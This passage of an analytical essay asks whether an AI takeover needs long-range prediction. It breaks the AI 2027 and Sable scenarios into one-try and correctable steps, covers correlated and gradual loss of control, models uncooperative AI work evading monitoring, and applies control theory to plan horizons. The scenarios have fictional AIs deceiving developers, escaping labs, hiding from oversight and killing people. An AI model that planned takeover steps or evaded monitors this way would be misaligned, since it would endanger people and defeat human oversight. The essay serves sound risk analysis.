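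Some one-try steps, like running for the last train, also leave room for correction along the way. An AI might have an advantage in such steps because it could react faster than people. *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast written as a story by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes an AI whose copies think at 60 times human speed. If officials hesitate for a minute, such an AI gets the equivalent of an hour to consider its next move. But thinking quickly doesn't make trucks or soldiers move faster, and the AI gets feedback only while the sensors and communications it relies on keep working.

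The remaining way to avoid having to predict an opponent's choice is to make it irrelevant. A chess player who sees a forced checkmate in three moves doesn't need to guess how the opponent will reply, because the player has an answer to every legal reply. This is easier when there are fewer possible replies, so an attacker may try to disable the other side before it can respond. However, the rules of chess fix the opponent's options, while real defenders may have options the attacker doesn't know about, such as an undocumented backup system.

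These methods can support one another. An attacker who waits may also build a larger margin, and so have less need to predict exactly how the defenders will respond. All of the methods shift effort into preparation, where the attacker gets plenty of feedback, but longer preparation also gives people more time to notice.

### Two scenarios, step by step

Two published stories describe takeovers in enough detail to show how their steps differ. The "race" ending of *AI 2027* begins after researchers at a fictional company, OpenBrain, find signs that its model Agent-4 is working against them. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the trust of officials, takes charge of much of the economy, and secretly bargains with its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2. The two AIs persuade their governments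 to replace both models with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which kills almost everyone in 2030.

The other story comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide, a company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, overnight on difficult mathematics. Galvanic will use the results to train Sable further, so Sable deliberately thinks in ways that the training will reinforce in all its future copies. After Galvanic releases the model to customers, these copies coordinate. They get a copy of Sable out of the company, gather money and computing power, and replace a smaller model with one that Sable has designed. Sable later causes a pandemic, which leaves people dependent on its medical help while robots take over their work. About three years after the overnight run, Sable understands itself well enough to redesign itself and becomes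 a superintelligence.

The table marks each main step as correctable if the AI can adjust along the way, repeatable if it can try again after a failure, or one-try. The classification is an interpretation because neither story labels its steps this way.

| AI | Step | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | Survives the committee's vote | One-try | A vote to stop would take it out of use, perhaps for good |
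| Agent-4 | Designs Agent-5 to serve it | Repeatable | It can experiment on small models first |
| Agent-5 | Wins trust and more autonomy | Correctable | It sees how officials respond |
| Agent-5 | Considers an early coup and rejects it | One-try | People could probably still shut it down |
| Agent-5 | Builds up factories and robots | Correctable | The work takes many months, with results throughout |
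| Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 | Hand over to Consensus-1 | Correctable | Both sides can monitor the replacement as it proceeds |
| Consensus-1 | Attacks humanity | Repeatable | People can no longer prevent a second attack |
| Sable | Shapes its own later training | One-try | It can't adjust the training once the overnight run is over |
| Sable | Gets a copy out of the company | Repeatable | It has several possible routes, if nobody notices a failure |
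| Sable | Gathers money, helpers and computing power | Correctable | It can drop whatever doesn't work |
| Sable | Replaces the smaller model | Repeatable | It can try again unless someone detects the change |
| Sable | Causes the pandemic | One-try | It can't call the disease back, and exposure could unite people against it |
| Sable | Replaces workers with robots | Correctable | The change takes years |
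| Sable | Redesigns itself | Repeatable | It gives up an early attempt and succeeds later |

In *AI 2027*, waiting makes the final attack less vulnerable to mistakes, so an error that would have ended the plan in 2027 would be only a setback in 2030. Late in 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could still "pull the plug", so it builds influence instead. Consensus-1 then waits unusually long by human standards, because each addition to its power improves its chance of success. By 2030 it controls armies of robots, and people know that they couldn't resist if it turned on them. When it attacks, drones kill the survivors, so the first strike doesn't have to reach everyone. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives another reason for waiting until 2030. By then, the AI has automated enough of the economy to survive without people.

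Sable needs more foresight, particularly at the start, when it has to predict how training will change it and can't make adjustments along the way. It also holds back from proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that was unsolved when the book came out, to avoid attracting attention. But the training step depends on software that Sable knows well and involves only a few engineers, who see good results and carry on as usual. The step isn't essential to the plot either. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the book with a video version in which Sable retrains itself directly, so it could, in principle, test the result and try again.

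The pandemic is harder to reconcile with the claim that decisive steps need little foresight. In SuperSummary's account, the disease spreads from a laboratory through a series of human lapses, including a distracted security monitor and a researcher who blames the symptoms on stress. If Sable had to foresee this whole chain, the plan would resemble the story of the guard's tone of voice, which AI Impacts considers beyond the ability of any intelligence. But Sable has pursued several routes into biological laboratories at once, so a failure at this one might not have ended the plan. Sable cannot correct the release itself, but once the disease is spreading, people depend on Sable's smaller model for treatment. This lets Sable follow events, influence who survives, and correct much of what happens afterwards.

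### Whether the AI can know its margin

A wide margin helps only if it is as wide as the AI believes, and the AI has to estimate it beforehand. The general's 1 in 128 chance of failure assumed that the seven messengers faced independent dangers. If they all have to cross the same bridge and the enemy has closed it, none of them will get through. Similarly, an AI might count on a thousand copies of itself for protection when a single countermeasure could stop them all.

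Titotal played chess against Stockfish in games where the program started without some of its pieces, and one reader misjudged the margin between them. The reader had put titotal's chance of winning at 1% if Stockfish lacked its queen and 50% if it also lacked a rook, but later admitted to a big mistake. Stockfish had never trained on such positions, while titotal could devise a strategy to suit them. The reader couldn't predict how the two would do under new conditions from how well they played ordinary chess. A takeover would be a far stranger contest, and people who realised what was happening might adapt too.

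The reply is that estimating a margin is usually easier than predicting a course of events. An engineer designing a footbridge estimates the heaviest plausible crowd and builds for several times that load, without forecasting where each pedestrian will stand. The statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable too, as Heninger and Johnson accept. An AI could also test parts of its plan beforehand and, if it doubted its estimate, collect more resources until it had enough to succeed even if the estimate was poor.

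This reply is strong for things the AI can measure, such as computers, factories and supplies, but weaker for the reactions of people who don't yet know they are under attack. The engineer can load a test bridge until it breaks, but an AI that tried out an open attack to see how people reacted would lose the secrecy its plan depends on. A large enough material advantage might make those reactions unimportant, as it does for Consensus-1. Until it has that advantage, the AI has to judge how people would respond to something they have never faced.

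### Stories whose writers choose the outcome

A simpler objection to the scenarios is that their steps work because somebody wrote them that way. Each step may look plausible even when the whole is unlikely. If a plan has ten necessary steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, the whole plan succeeds only about 35% of the time, and a story in which every step succeeds leaves out the cases where it fails.

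A plan with many steps is more likely to succeed if the AI can retry some of them. If it can try eight of the ten steps twice, with a 90% chance each time, each of those eight succeeds 99% of the time, and the whole plan succeeds about 75% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real failures tend to be correlated, since one exposed attempt may spoil the next. But the example shows why it matters whether a scenario contains two one-try steps or ten.

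Both writing teams also claim less for their plots than the objection supposes. According to SuperSummary, the coda to the Sable story presents the details as illustrations and only the ending as a prediction. *AI 2027*, by contrast, was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular ending. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe it as close to their single most likely timeline, although their median date for human-level AI is somewhat later. They compare guessing the strategy of an AI more capable than themselves to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

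Bostrom goes further and argues that any concrete scenario gives only a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, because it might find a better plan than any human can invent. This is true if the scenario would work, but that is the point in dispute. Showing that a plan requires little long-range prediction does not show that it would succeed.

The vote on Agent-4 is a good example of the decisions that writing *AI 2027* required. Agent-4 is already under suspicion before the vote, and one changed vote would have produced a tie. *AI 2027* also has a second ending, which starts from the same decision but leaves humans in control.

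## The case that takeover needs no decisive step

Agent-4 has to survive a committee's vote, and Sable can't call back its pandemic, so both stories contain a few steps that must work the first time. Other writers describe ways people could lose control without any AI taking such a step. If they are right, the first premise of the argument from one-try steps, that a takeover contains at least one step the AI can't attempt twice, is false.

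### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage. A single AI can hold a unilateral advantage, and several AIs acting together can hold a coordination advantage. The other two kinds are short-term and long-term correlation advantages, which require no cooperation. AIs have a correlation advantage if people would lose control once all of those AIs sought power in harmful ways within the given period, even if the AIs didn't know about one another.

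As an example of correlation, one AI might copy itself out of a laboratory and spread through server farms in one country. Later, a second AI that doesn't know about the first might do the same elsewhere. If this happens often enough and people can't contain the AIs, humans could end up powerless even though the AIs never worked together and may even have fought one another.

For many AIs to seek power within a short period, something has to make their choices coincide. Suppose people would lose control only if 20 AIs all sought power in the same week, and each had an even chance of doing so. If the AIs chose independently, the chance that all 20 would seek power is about one in a million. If a war raised each AI's chance to 95%, the chance for all 20 would be about 36%. Carlsmith mentions wars and natural disasters as possible triggers, because they could make a power grab more likely to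 succeed for many AIs at once. One AI's visible attempt could also set off the others, for example if they expected to be worse off once it was caught.

Over a long period, the AIs' timing matters less, but people have longer to respond. If the second escape comes six months after the first instead of a few days, people may have regained full control in between.

The last column of the table is an interpretation, since Carlsmith doesn't sort the kinds by whether they need a one-try step.

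| Kind of advantage | What has to happen | Does an AI's act have to work the first time? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries to take over | Often, because people may stop it for good if it fails |
| Coordination | Several AIs agree to act together | Often, because an AI that refuses to join could expose the plan |
| Correlation, short period | Many AIs seek power at about the same time | No single act has to work, but enough AIs must act before people recover |
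| Correlation, long period | Many AIs seek power over months or years | No, because later attempts can make up for failed ones |

Carlsmith thinks a unilateral advantage is the kind people have the best chance of preventing, by keeping the rest of the world strong compared with any one AI. But they may need other powerful AIs to do this, and those AIs could together have a coordination advantage. Cutting off communication between AIs would help against coordination but not against correlation. Safeguards against a decisive strike could therefore leave people exposed to takeovers that don't need one.

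### Losing control without an attacker

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that people could lose control before any AI or group of AIs has a decisive advantage. The commenter expects growing AI capability to favour arrangements that give people less say, and thinks any takeover would follow from that.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described two failures of this general kind in *What failure looks like* (2019). David Johnston, of the research group EleutherAI, summarises them in *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026). In the first, AI systems become so complex that people can no longer measure whether they are getting what they want, and the systems eventually stop cooperating with efforts to improve oversight. In the second, AI development produces patterns of behaviour that are hard to observe and tend to expand their own influence, until these patterns dominate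 what the systems do.

Feedback drives both failures. In the first, people supply it by rewarding whatever they can measure. A hospital rewarded for short waiting lists gets the same reward whether it shortens them by treating patients faster or by making it harder to join. In the second, selection supplies the feedback, because behaviour that gains influence becomes more common, even without a plan. Neither kind of feedback comes from an AI checking its progress towards a takeover.

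The second failure can still end suddenly. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Christiano expects people to reach a point where they could not recover if many automated systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then put some systems in conditions unlike those they were trained in. Their failures would make the shock worse and cause other systems to fail. The collapse may take only days, but no AI has to choose when it happens.

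The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative existential risks. A decisive risk is one of sudden catastrophe, typically caused by an extremely capable AI. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that weaken society until it can't withstand a shock it would once have survived. These harms feed back into one another. If false information makes people distrust their government, for instance, the government will find it harder to deal with mass unemployment, which may reduce trust further.

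In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow erosion of human control driven by incentives. As Johnston notes, they stress that making AIs follow their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent it. Market competition can provide the feedback. Even if every AI does what its owner asks, a company that replaces staff with AI sees its costs fall and replaces more, and its rivals see the savings and copy it.

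These accounts require a steady push in one direction, not the ability to see far ahead, so a limit on prediction is no argument against them. A casino can't predict where the roulette ball will land, but on a wheel with 37 pockets it expects to keep 2.7% of every even-money bet. Over 10,000 one-euro bets, this comes to about 270 euros, which is more than the 100 or so by which luck typically moves the total.

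But the casino keeps its edge because the rules stay the same, whereas people who notice they are losing control can change the rules, and a gradual process gives them time and many chances to do so. These accounts therefore have to explain why people would fail to use those chances. The commenter who expects a loss of control without a decisive advantage points out that a process can be unstoppable in practice because people can't stop it or because they won't. For example, a company might know how to return to human staff but refuse because it would go bankrupt.

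Dependence on AI is also not enough by itself. Another commenter says that fifty years ago, relying on an AI in everyone's phone to find the grocery store would have sounded like giving it a dangerous amount of power. Yet nobody worries that phone assistants will all start giving wrong directions. But the gradual accounts concern systems that can extend their own influence, which phone assistants cannot do.

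### EleutherAI's model of a slow drift

Johnston models one version of the gradual account quantitatively. The model divides the work that AIs do to build the next generation of AIs into a cooperative and an uncooperative share. Work is uncooperative if thorough later audits would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to pass the same trait on to successors. Cooperative AIs and people produce some uncooperative work by accident, which Johnston calls leakage. Uncooperative work also reproduces itself and helps to hide misbehaviour, while people and cooperative AIs look for misbehaviour and fix part of what they find.

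| Assumption | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour that developers observe today | 2.5% of AI work | Company monitoring and simulated tests |
| Part of all misbehaviour that they observe | 50% | Loose comparisons, with a plausible range of 30–90% |
| Uncooperative share today | 5% | 2.5% divided by 50% |
| Leakage | 6.2% of cooperative work | Chosen to reproduce today's estimated level and trend |
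| Self-propagation | Same rate as cooperative work | A starting point without strong evidence |
| Evasion compared with monitoring | Twice as productive | Judgement |
| Part of the intercepted work that is lost | 70% | Rule of thumb |

With these values, the uncooperative share rises from 5% to about 25% and stays there. At that point, once human labour has become negligible, 25 of every 100 units of AI work are uncooperative. These reproduce themselves, and the 75 cooperative units leak another 4.65, making 29.65. Monitoring covers only about 34% of misbehaviour, because the uncooperative work has made hiding easier. Developers have fixed about 56% of what they have documented, so they intercept roughly 19% of the 29.65 units and leave 24.05. The interception also destroys some work, which reduces total output to about 96.1, so the uncooperative share is still about 25%.

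This balance is delicate. In *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control to AI?*, Johnston reports that raising the rate of self-propagation by 3–4% is enough to produce full takeover in the model. Tripling the investment in monitoring keeps the share below 10%, his threshold for a high-risk path. When he varied the uncertain values together, about 35% of the simulated futures stayed below that threshold.

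No AI in the model makes a decisive move. Nothing special happens when AI labour overtakes human labour, and no single handoff determines whether people keep control. But Johnston acknowledges that this smoothness comes partly from how he built the model. It holds the rates of leakage and self-propagation constant, and a sudden jump in leakage would produce an abrupt failure. It also leaves out open conflict between uncooperative AIs and the rest, which could become important as the uncooperative AIs' share grows. A 25% share is not yet a takeover, and the model can't show whether drift alone would lead to one.

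The assumption that all misbehaviour passes itself on is also doubtful. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* says uncooperative traits still can't survive without human help. If only a tenth of misbehaviour were self-propagating, the uncooperative share would settle at around 1.5%. Johnston expects the self-propagating proportion to rise but doesn't know how far, and puts little weight on the model's results as predictions.

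The model is more informative about the feedback people would get. In its simulations, observed misbehaviour usually rises along with actual misbehaviour. If observed misbehaviour is no higher than today when AI labour matches human labour, 60% of the simulated futures end well, compared with 29% if it is higher. But for every path that ends well, there is one that ends badly whose observed misbehaviour rate stays within two percentage points of the good path's rate indefinitely. A sudden change is easier to spot, because newly uncooperative AIs need time to develop ways of hiding. Johnston had to assume that developers observe only about 7% of misbehaviour, far below the plausible range, to build a smooth path to near-total takeover with no such warning.

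### One-shot as a whole

Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, that a project can be one-shot as a whole even if most of its parts can be retried. The founders of a shoe company can redesign the shoe many times, but they usually get only one attempt at the company before the money or the staff's patience runs out. He calls it a fallacy of composition to conclude that the whole is forgiving because its parts are, so on his view the many small steps in a gradual account of takeover don't imply many tries.

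His main historical example, apart from some lost space probes, is the defence of France. In 1929, France began to build the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along much of its border. It left a gap at the Ardennes forest because its commanders expected a German army to take at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940, the Germans came through faster, with aircraft protecting their columns, and France fell. French soldiers who lost a skirmish could fight again the next day, but France could not go back to 1929 and fortify the Ardennes. The German battalions crossed one after another, but this did not give France another chance, because nobody could build a new line of forts before the next battalion arrived.

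One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, drawing on military historians, disputes this account of the forts. The commenter argues that France meant them to steer the Germans into Belgium, where the main French army would meet them in a single great battle. On this reading, the forts worked as intended but the army lost the battle. The failure was then in a different part of the plan, but France still had no second try.

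Another commenter uses control theory to explain the defeat, saying that France overestimated how long the Germans would take to advance and underestimated how long its own response would take. This is a more precise diagnosis than calling the war one-shot. French commanders received reports during the invasion but couldn't move troops quickly enough to use them. If they had been able to reach the Ardennes in a day, the war would still have been one-shot, but their forecast would have mattered much less.

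Yudkowsky's argument counts against the view that a gradual loss of control must be recoverable. It doesn't show that a one-shot project requires long-range prediction, because such a project may still allow corrections along the way. Someone running for the last train, for example, has only one chance to catch it but can change course while running.

Another objection is that every extinction threat is one-shot, because nobody can undo extinction, so the label adds nothing. A commenter replies by distinguishing a critical try, in which the attempt is likely to prevent further attempts, from a deadline. An approaching asteroid sets a deadline, because if a mission to deflect it fails, people can send another as long as there is time. Launching a superintelligence could be a critical try, because it might stop people from trying again. The slow erosion that Kulveit and colleagues describe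 is more like a deadline, though nobody knows the date.

### Whether the AI's project is one-shot too

If humanity has only one try at keeping control, an AI might have only one try at taking it. A reader asked Yudkowsky whether this meant the first takeover attempt would probably fail. Another commenter answered that a war is one-shot for both sides, and one of them often wins. The German plan of 1940 also had to work the first time, and it did. An attacker can win with a flawed plan if the defence goes worse.

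A single contest gives the weaker side a better chance than a series does. A player who wins 60% of individual games wins about 68% of best-of-five matches. Having only one try would therefore reduce a more capable AI's advantage but not remove it. One commenter thinks the difficulty disappears when the gap is wide enough, as when an adult plays a single game of chess against a baby. The reader who had asked the question replied that chess can be tested completely on a computer, while human society is full of feedback loops that nobody understands well.

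The two projects also have different aims. People want to keep control indefinitely, so they have to avoid a fatal mistake with each new generation of AI. A particular AI may get only one chance to take over, since its developers can retrain or replace it, but a different AI may succeed where it failed. In the gradual accounts, humanity's project can be one-shot even though there may be no AI with a plan to take over.

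### Aiming for a point of no return and passing one

An attacker who aims for a point of no return has to judge where it is. The German planners had to estimate whether their army could get through the Ardennes before the French arrived. An AI planning an open takeover would have to judge whether people could still stop it, which may never be clear. Carlsmith notes that there may be a succession of systems, each somewhat more likely than the last to succeed if it tried, with no definite moment at which an AI gains a decisive advantage.

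People can also pass a point of no return that nobody aimed for. A village may lose its language because parents speak the national language to their children, hoping it will help them find work. For decades, any family can change its mind, but eventually nobody speaks the old language well enough to teach it. This outcome is irreversible, but it didn't require a one-try step or a forecast, and the villagers may not notice when it becomes inevitable.

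If people lost control to AI in this way, chaos would not protect them. It might make their position worse, because they are the ones who would need to know how close the point of no return was. They would need less foresight if they stayed well away from it. Johnston sketches a warning system based on this principle, with a green zone where the risk is low and measurements are reliable, an orange zone that serves as a buffer, and a red zone where either the risk is too high or the measurements are failing. The buffer has to be wide enough for people to notice the warning and act before they reach the red zone. The scheme also assumes that they start in the green zone, and it doesn't guarantee a warning for anyone already in the red zone.

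## How long a plan can run without correction

The positions so far depend on how long an agent can go without correcting its course before errors spoil the result. When errors grow at a steady rate, a short formula gives that time. Control theory also shows how much feedback an agent needs to stabilize an unstable system, and when it can do without feedback.

### The horizon formula

Suppose a planner knows the state of the world to within a small error δ. In a chaotic system the error grows exponentially, so after a time t it has reached δe<sup>λt</sup>, where e is about 2.718 and λ is the Lyapunov exponent. The step fails once the error exceeds the margin M. Setting δe<sup>λT</sup> equal to M and solving for T gives

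T = (1/λ) ln(M/δ),

where ln is the natural logarithm. T is the longest uncorrected window that the step can survive. If M is instead the error at which a forecast becomes no better than the long-run average, the same formula gives the prediction horizon.

Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues derive this formula in *Predictability*, a review of chaos theory. They point out that T depends mainly on λ and only weakly on the starting error and the tolerance, because a logarithm grows slowly. An error grows by a factor of e in each interval of 1/λ. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds ln(1000)/λ to T, or about 6.9 of these intervals. Another thousandfold improvement adds the same amount, as does a tolerance a thousand times wider. Slowing the growth of errors helps much more, because halving λ doubles T.

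### A worked example

Suppose an error starts at 1, doubles every day, and makes the plan fail when it reaches 100. The units could be kilometres off course or soldiers in the wrong place. The error is 64 after six days and 128 after seven, and the formula gives about 6.6 days as the longest the plan can run without correction. Suppose also that each correction returns the error to 1.

| Plan | Longest time without correction | Largest error | Result |
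|---|---|---|---|
| One year, corrected daily | 1 day | 2 | Succeeds |
| Three days, uncorrected | 3 days | 8 | Succeeds |
| Thirty days, corrected every six days | 6 days | 64 | Succeeds |
| One year, corrected weekly | 7 days | 128 | Fails in the first week |
| Thirty days, uncorrected | 30 days | About 10<sup>9</sup> | Fails |

The time between corrections matters, not the total length of the plan. The error in a year-long plan with daily corrections never rises above 2, while the error in a thirty-day step without corrections exceeds its margin by a factor of ten million.

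A planner that has to take the thirty-day step could measure the starting state a thousand times more accurately, but that would extend its window only to 16.6 days. To reach thirty days, it would need about ten million times more accuracy. It could also reach thirty days if errors doubled every four and a half days instead of every day, or if it could measure the state again and correct its course four times along the way. Besides new information, each correction would require the power to shift the outcome by up to 64 units.

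This arithmetic supports the feedback reply on the year-long plan and the chaos-based objection on the thirty-day step. An AI far better informed than its opponents could predict only days further ahead, though those extra days could determine whether a ten-day step succeeds.

### When small errors grow faster than large ones

The formula assumes, often wrongly, that errors of every size grow at the same rate. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies change much faster than large ones, so a small error grows quickly at first and more slowly as it gets larger. *Predictability in the large* replaces the single Lyapunov exponent with a growth rate that depends on the size of the error, δ. In fully developed turbulence, this rate is proportional to 1/δ², so an error a tenth as large grows a hundred times as fast. Simulations of simplified turbulence confirm the rule, though it would be hard to observe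 in experiments.

*An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* finds the window in such a system by adding up the time the error spends at each size as it grows to the margin. The window is usually longer than the simple formula gives, because large errors grow more slowly than the exponent for tiny errors implies. But better measurement adds almost nothing to it. With the turbulence rule, the window is proportional to M² − δ², so a planner who measures the starting state to a tenth of the margin already has 99% of the window that perfect measurement would give. The window therefore has a ceiling, whereas under the simple formula each improvement in measurement keeps lengthening it. Weather, where disturbances grow fastest in storm clouds, behaves somewhat like this.

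If political events resembled turbulence, better information would lengthen an AI's window by less than the simple formula implies, although everyone's window would be longer. Nobody has measured whether political events resemble turbulence in this way.

### How much feedback is enough

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate at which a controller must receive information to keep an unstable system within bounds. Suppose an object could be anywhere in a range two metres wide, and the range doubles every day. After one day, it is four metres wide. A scout then reports whether the object is in the left or the right half, which is one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The report cuts the range back to two metres, and the controller shifts the object so that the range is centred again. One bit a day is enough to repeat this forever. If the range tripled every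 day, one bit a day would not be enough, because the range would still grow by half each day.

In general, if errors grow by factors a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub> and so on in different directions during each step, the controller needs more than

log<sub>2</sub> a<sub>1</sub> + log<sub>2</sub> a<sub>2</sub> + …

bits per step. Directions in which errors shrink don't count. If errors double in one direction and quadruple in another, the controller needs more than 1 + 2 = 3 bits. Heninger's pinball, with errors that grow fivefold at each bounce, would require about 2.3 bits per bounce.

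The original theorem applied to linear systems without noise. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with more general forms of it. Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, extended it to systems that random disturbances keep pushing off course. They looked for the minimum data rate, below which no method of coding the messages or choosing the corrections would work. Greater intelligence can't lower this minimum, though a less intelligent controller may need a considerably higher rate.

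The original theorem assumes that a sensor measures the system perfectly and that only the link to the controller is limited. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, study limits on the sensor instead. They prove that even with a perfect link, the observations must supply information at least as fast as the unstable part of the system expands. Their guarantee of control requires more than this minimum when the remaining uncertainty doesn't follow a bell curve.

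An AI could need quite little information to keep a plan on course. One well-chosen bit a day is enough to control an error that doubles daily, and that is far less than any forecast of the year ahead would require. But the bit has to be about whatever is going wrong, and it has to arrive in time to be used. If the plan depends on whether a guard has moved, a million bits about the weather won't help.

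The theorem applies to control that continues indefinitely. A one-try step needs control only until it ends, so an agent can complete it without feedback if it fits within the window T. If it takes longer than T, information collected beforehand can't replace the bits that feedback would have supplied, unless that information was accurate enough to lengthen the window.

### Controlling chaos with small pushes

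Until 1990, many scientists thought chaotic systems could not be controlled, even with feedback. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000) quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said in 1985 that chaotic motion is generally "neither predictable nor controllable". Dyson was responding to the mathematician John von Neumann's hope, in the early 1950s, that small pushes in the right places could turn unstable motion into stable motion.

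Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to do what von Neumann had imagined, and laboratory experiments soon confirmed it. Their method relies on the fact that a chaotic system, though it never repeats itself, keeps passing close to motions that would repeat if nothing disturbed them. Near one of these unstable orbits, errors shrink in some directions and grow in others. A ball bearing on a saddle behaves similarly, rolling towards the middle from the front or back but falling off at the sides. The controller proceeds as follows:

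1. It studies recordings of the system, picks an orbit with useful behaviour, and works out how a small change in one setting moves the system nearby. It doesn't need to know the system's equations.
2. It waits until the system comes close to the chosen orbit by itself.
3. At each pass, it measures how far off the system is and adjusts the setting so that the next pass falls on a direction in which errors shrink.
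4. It repeats this at every pass, usually with smaller and smaller adjustments.

A formula for the size of an animal population shows how small the pushes can be. If x is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible, next year's is rx(1 − x), where r is the growth setting. At r = 3.9 the population is chaotic, but one value, about 0.7436, would repeat exactly if nothing disturbed it. A population 0.001 above this value would be 0.0019 below it a year later, and the error would keep growing by a factor of about 1.9 each year. If the controller raises r to 3.91 for one year while the population is 0.001 too high, a change of about a quarter of one percent, next year's population lands within about 0.00001 of 0.7436.

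Ott and colleagues think chaos can be an advantage. Small pushes change a regular system only slightly, but a chaotic system has many different orbits, and a controller can use small pushes to switch between them without rebuilding the system.

This is strong evidence for the feedback reply, but it helps little with a one-try step. The method depends on waiting, and the wait gets longer as the available pushes get smaller. In the example Ott and colleagues simulated, a controller whose largest push was a tenth as strong would wait about fifteen times as long on average. The attempt may also fail, and then the system wanders off and the controller has to wait for it to return. Noise can also knock the system off its orbit later, which means another wait. These failures are harmless in a laboratory, but the method would lose much of its value if a failed attempt led to the controller's arrest.

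The method also keeps a system in a pattern it already visits. Governments don't periodically hand power to an AI for a short time, so the AI couldn't wait for that to happen and then stabilise it. The AI would have to create a new pattern, which usually takes more than small pushes.

### Control without looking

The one-try argument infers that an agent without feedback must have foresight. But some actions work without either, as Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, explain with a general limit on control. They measure uncertainty about a system in bits and prove that

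reduction in uncertainty with feedback ≤ greatest reduction without feedback + bits observed.

Each bit of observation adds at most one bit of control. How much a controller can achieve without observing anything depends on the actions available to it.

Suppose a lamp in a locked room has a button outside that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. Someone who wants the room dark but can't see whether the lamp is lit gains nothing by pressing the button. A glimpse under the door would give them the one bit of information they need. With a separate off switch, they wouldn't need to look, because the switch leaves the lamp off whatever state it was in.

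Touchette and Lloyd apply the rule to the control of chaos. If every available push leaves errors growing, a controller that doesn't observe the system can't control it, and its pushes only disturb the system further. In such cases, a plan that loses feedback fails once the window runs out. This doesn't apply to an agent with the equivalent of an off switch, meaning a push that stops errors from growing.

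A pendulum with a rigid rod, for example, soon falls if it is balanced upside down on a fixed pivot. For a rod 10 cm long, an error in the angle grows by a factor of e roughly every tenth of a second. If the pendulum starts a thousandth of a degree from vertical, it leans by ten degrees after about a second. Starting a thousand times closer to vertical delays this by only 0.7 seconds. Someone could keep the pendulum upright by watching it and moving the pivot, as people do when they balance a broom on one hand.

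Shaking the pivot up and down fast enough also keeps the pendulum upright, without any measurement of its position. When the rod tilts, each shake makes it wobble slightly. It leans a little further while the shaking pushes it back towards vertical than while the shaking pushes it over, so the pushes don't cancel, and their average effect is to move the rod back towards vertical.

Let the rod have length l and the tilt be a small angle φ. Gravity accelerates the tilt at a rate of gφ/l, where g is 9.81 m/s². If the pivot moves a distance a above and below its middle position at angular frequency ω, the shaking produces an average acceleration of a²ω²φ/2l² in the opposite direction. The pendulum stays up if the shaking wins, which requires

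a²ω² > 2gl.

*Interfacial fluid instabilities and Kapitsa pendula* (2015) takes this condition from an averaging argument by the physicists Landau and Lifshitz. *Kapitza's Pendulum as a Classical Prelude to Floquet-Magnus Theory* (Krondorfer, Kainz and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent condition by a more systematic method.

For a 10 cm rod whose pivot vibrates 1 cm either way, ω must exceed about 140 radians per second, or 22 cycles per second. The pivot's top speed is then 1.4 m/s, the speed a stone reaches after falling 10 cm. A vibration of half a centimetre either way would require 45 cycles per second.

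Nobody has to know which way the pendulum is leaning or predict what it will do next. Whoever sets up the motor has to know the length of the rod and the strength of gravity, but these don't change while the pendulum swings. The condition applies only to small, fast vibrations. Shaking the pivot much harder can make the upright position unstable again or even produce chaos. If the motor stops, the pendulum falls within seconds.

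An agent can therefore succeed without feedback or long-range prediction if it has an action that leads to the same result from many starting points, and enough general knowledge to recognise it. For example, a farmer who shuts the only gate keeps the sheep in the field without knowing where any of them is standing. Whether a takeover could rely on actions like this depends on facts about armies, computers and governments, which can't be learned from the pendulum.

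### Several one-try steps in a row

A plan may contain several steps that allow only one try. If the agent can look around and correct its course between them, errors don't carry over from one step to the next. In the worked example, ten three-day steps with no correction during them would each end with an error of 8, provided the planner brought the error back to 1 between steps.

The risk of failure does add up, however. If each step has an independent 90% chance of success, a five-step plan succeeds about 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>) and a ten-step plan about 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>). To have a 90% chance of completing ten steps, the agent needs about a 99% chance at each one.

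These figures change if the same causes affect several steps. Suppose a burglar's steps all depend on the owners being away. There is a 5% chance that they are home, in which case every step fails, and otherwise each step succeeds about 94.7% of the time. Each step still has about a 90% chance of success overall, but the whole plan is more likely to succeed than multiplying those chances would suggest. In the extreme case, one hidden condition decides every step, so they all succeed or all fail.

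Conditions that are good for one step can also be bad for another, as when one needs a dark night and the other a bright one. In the worst case, failures never coincide. If each of ten steps fails in a different 10% of cases, the plan fails in every case.

| Steps, each with a 90% chance | Failures never coincide | Independent | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 59% | 72% | 90% |
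| 10 | 0% | 35% | 55% | 90% |

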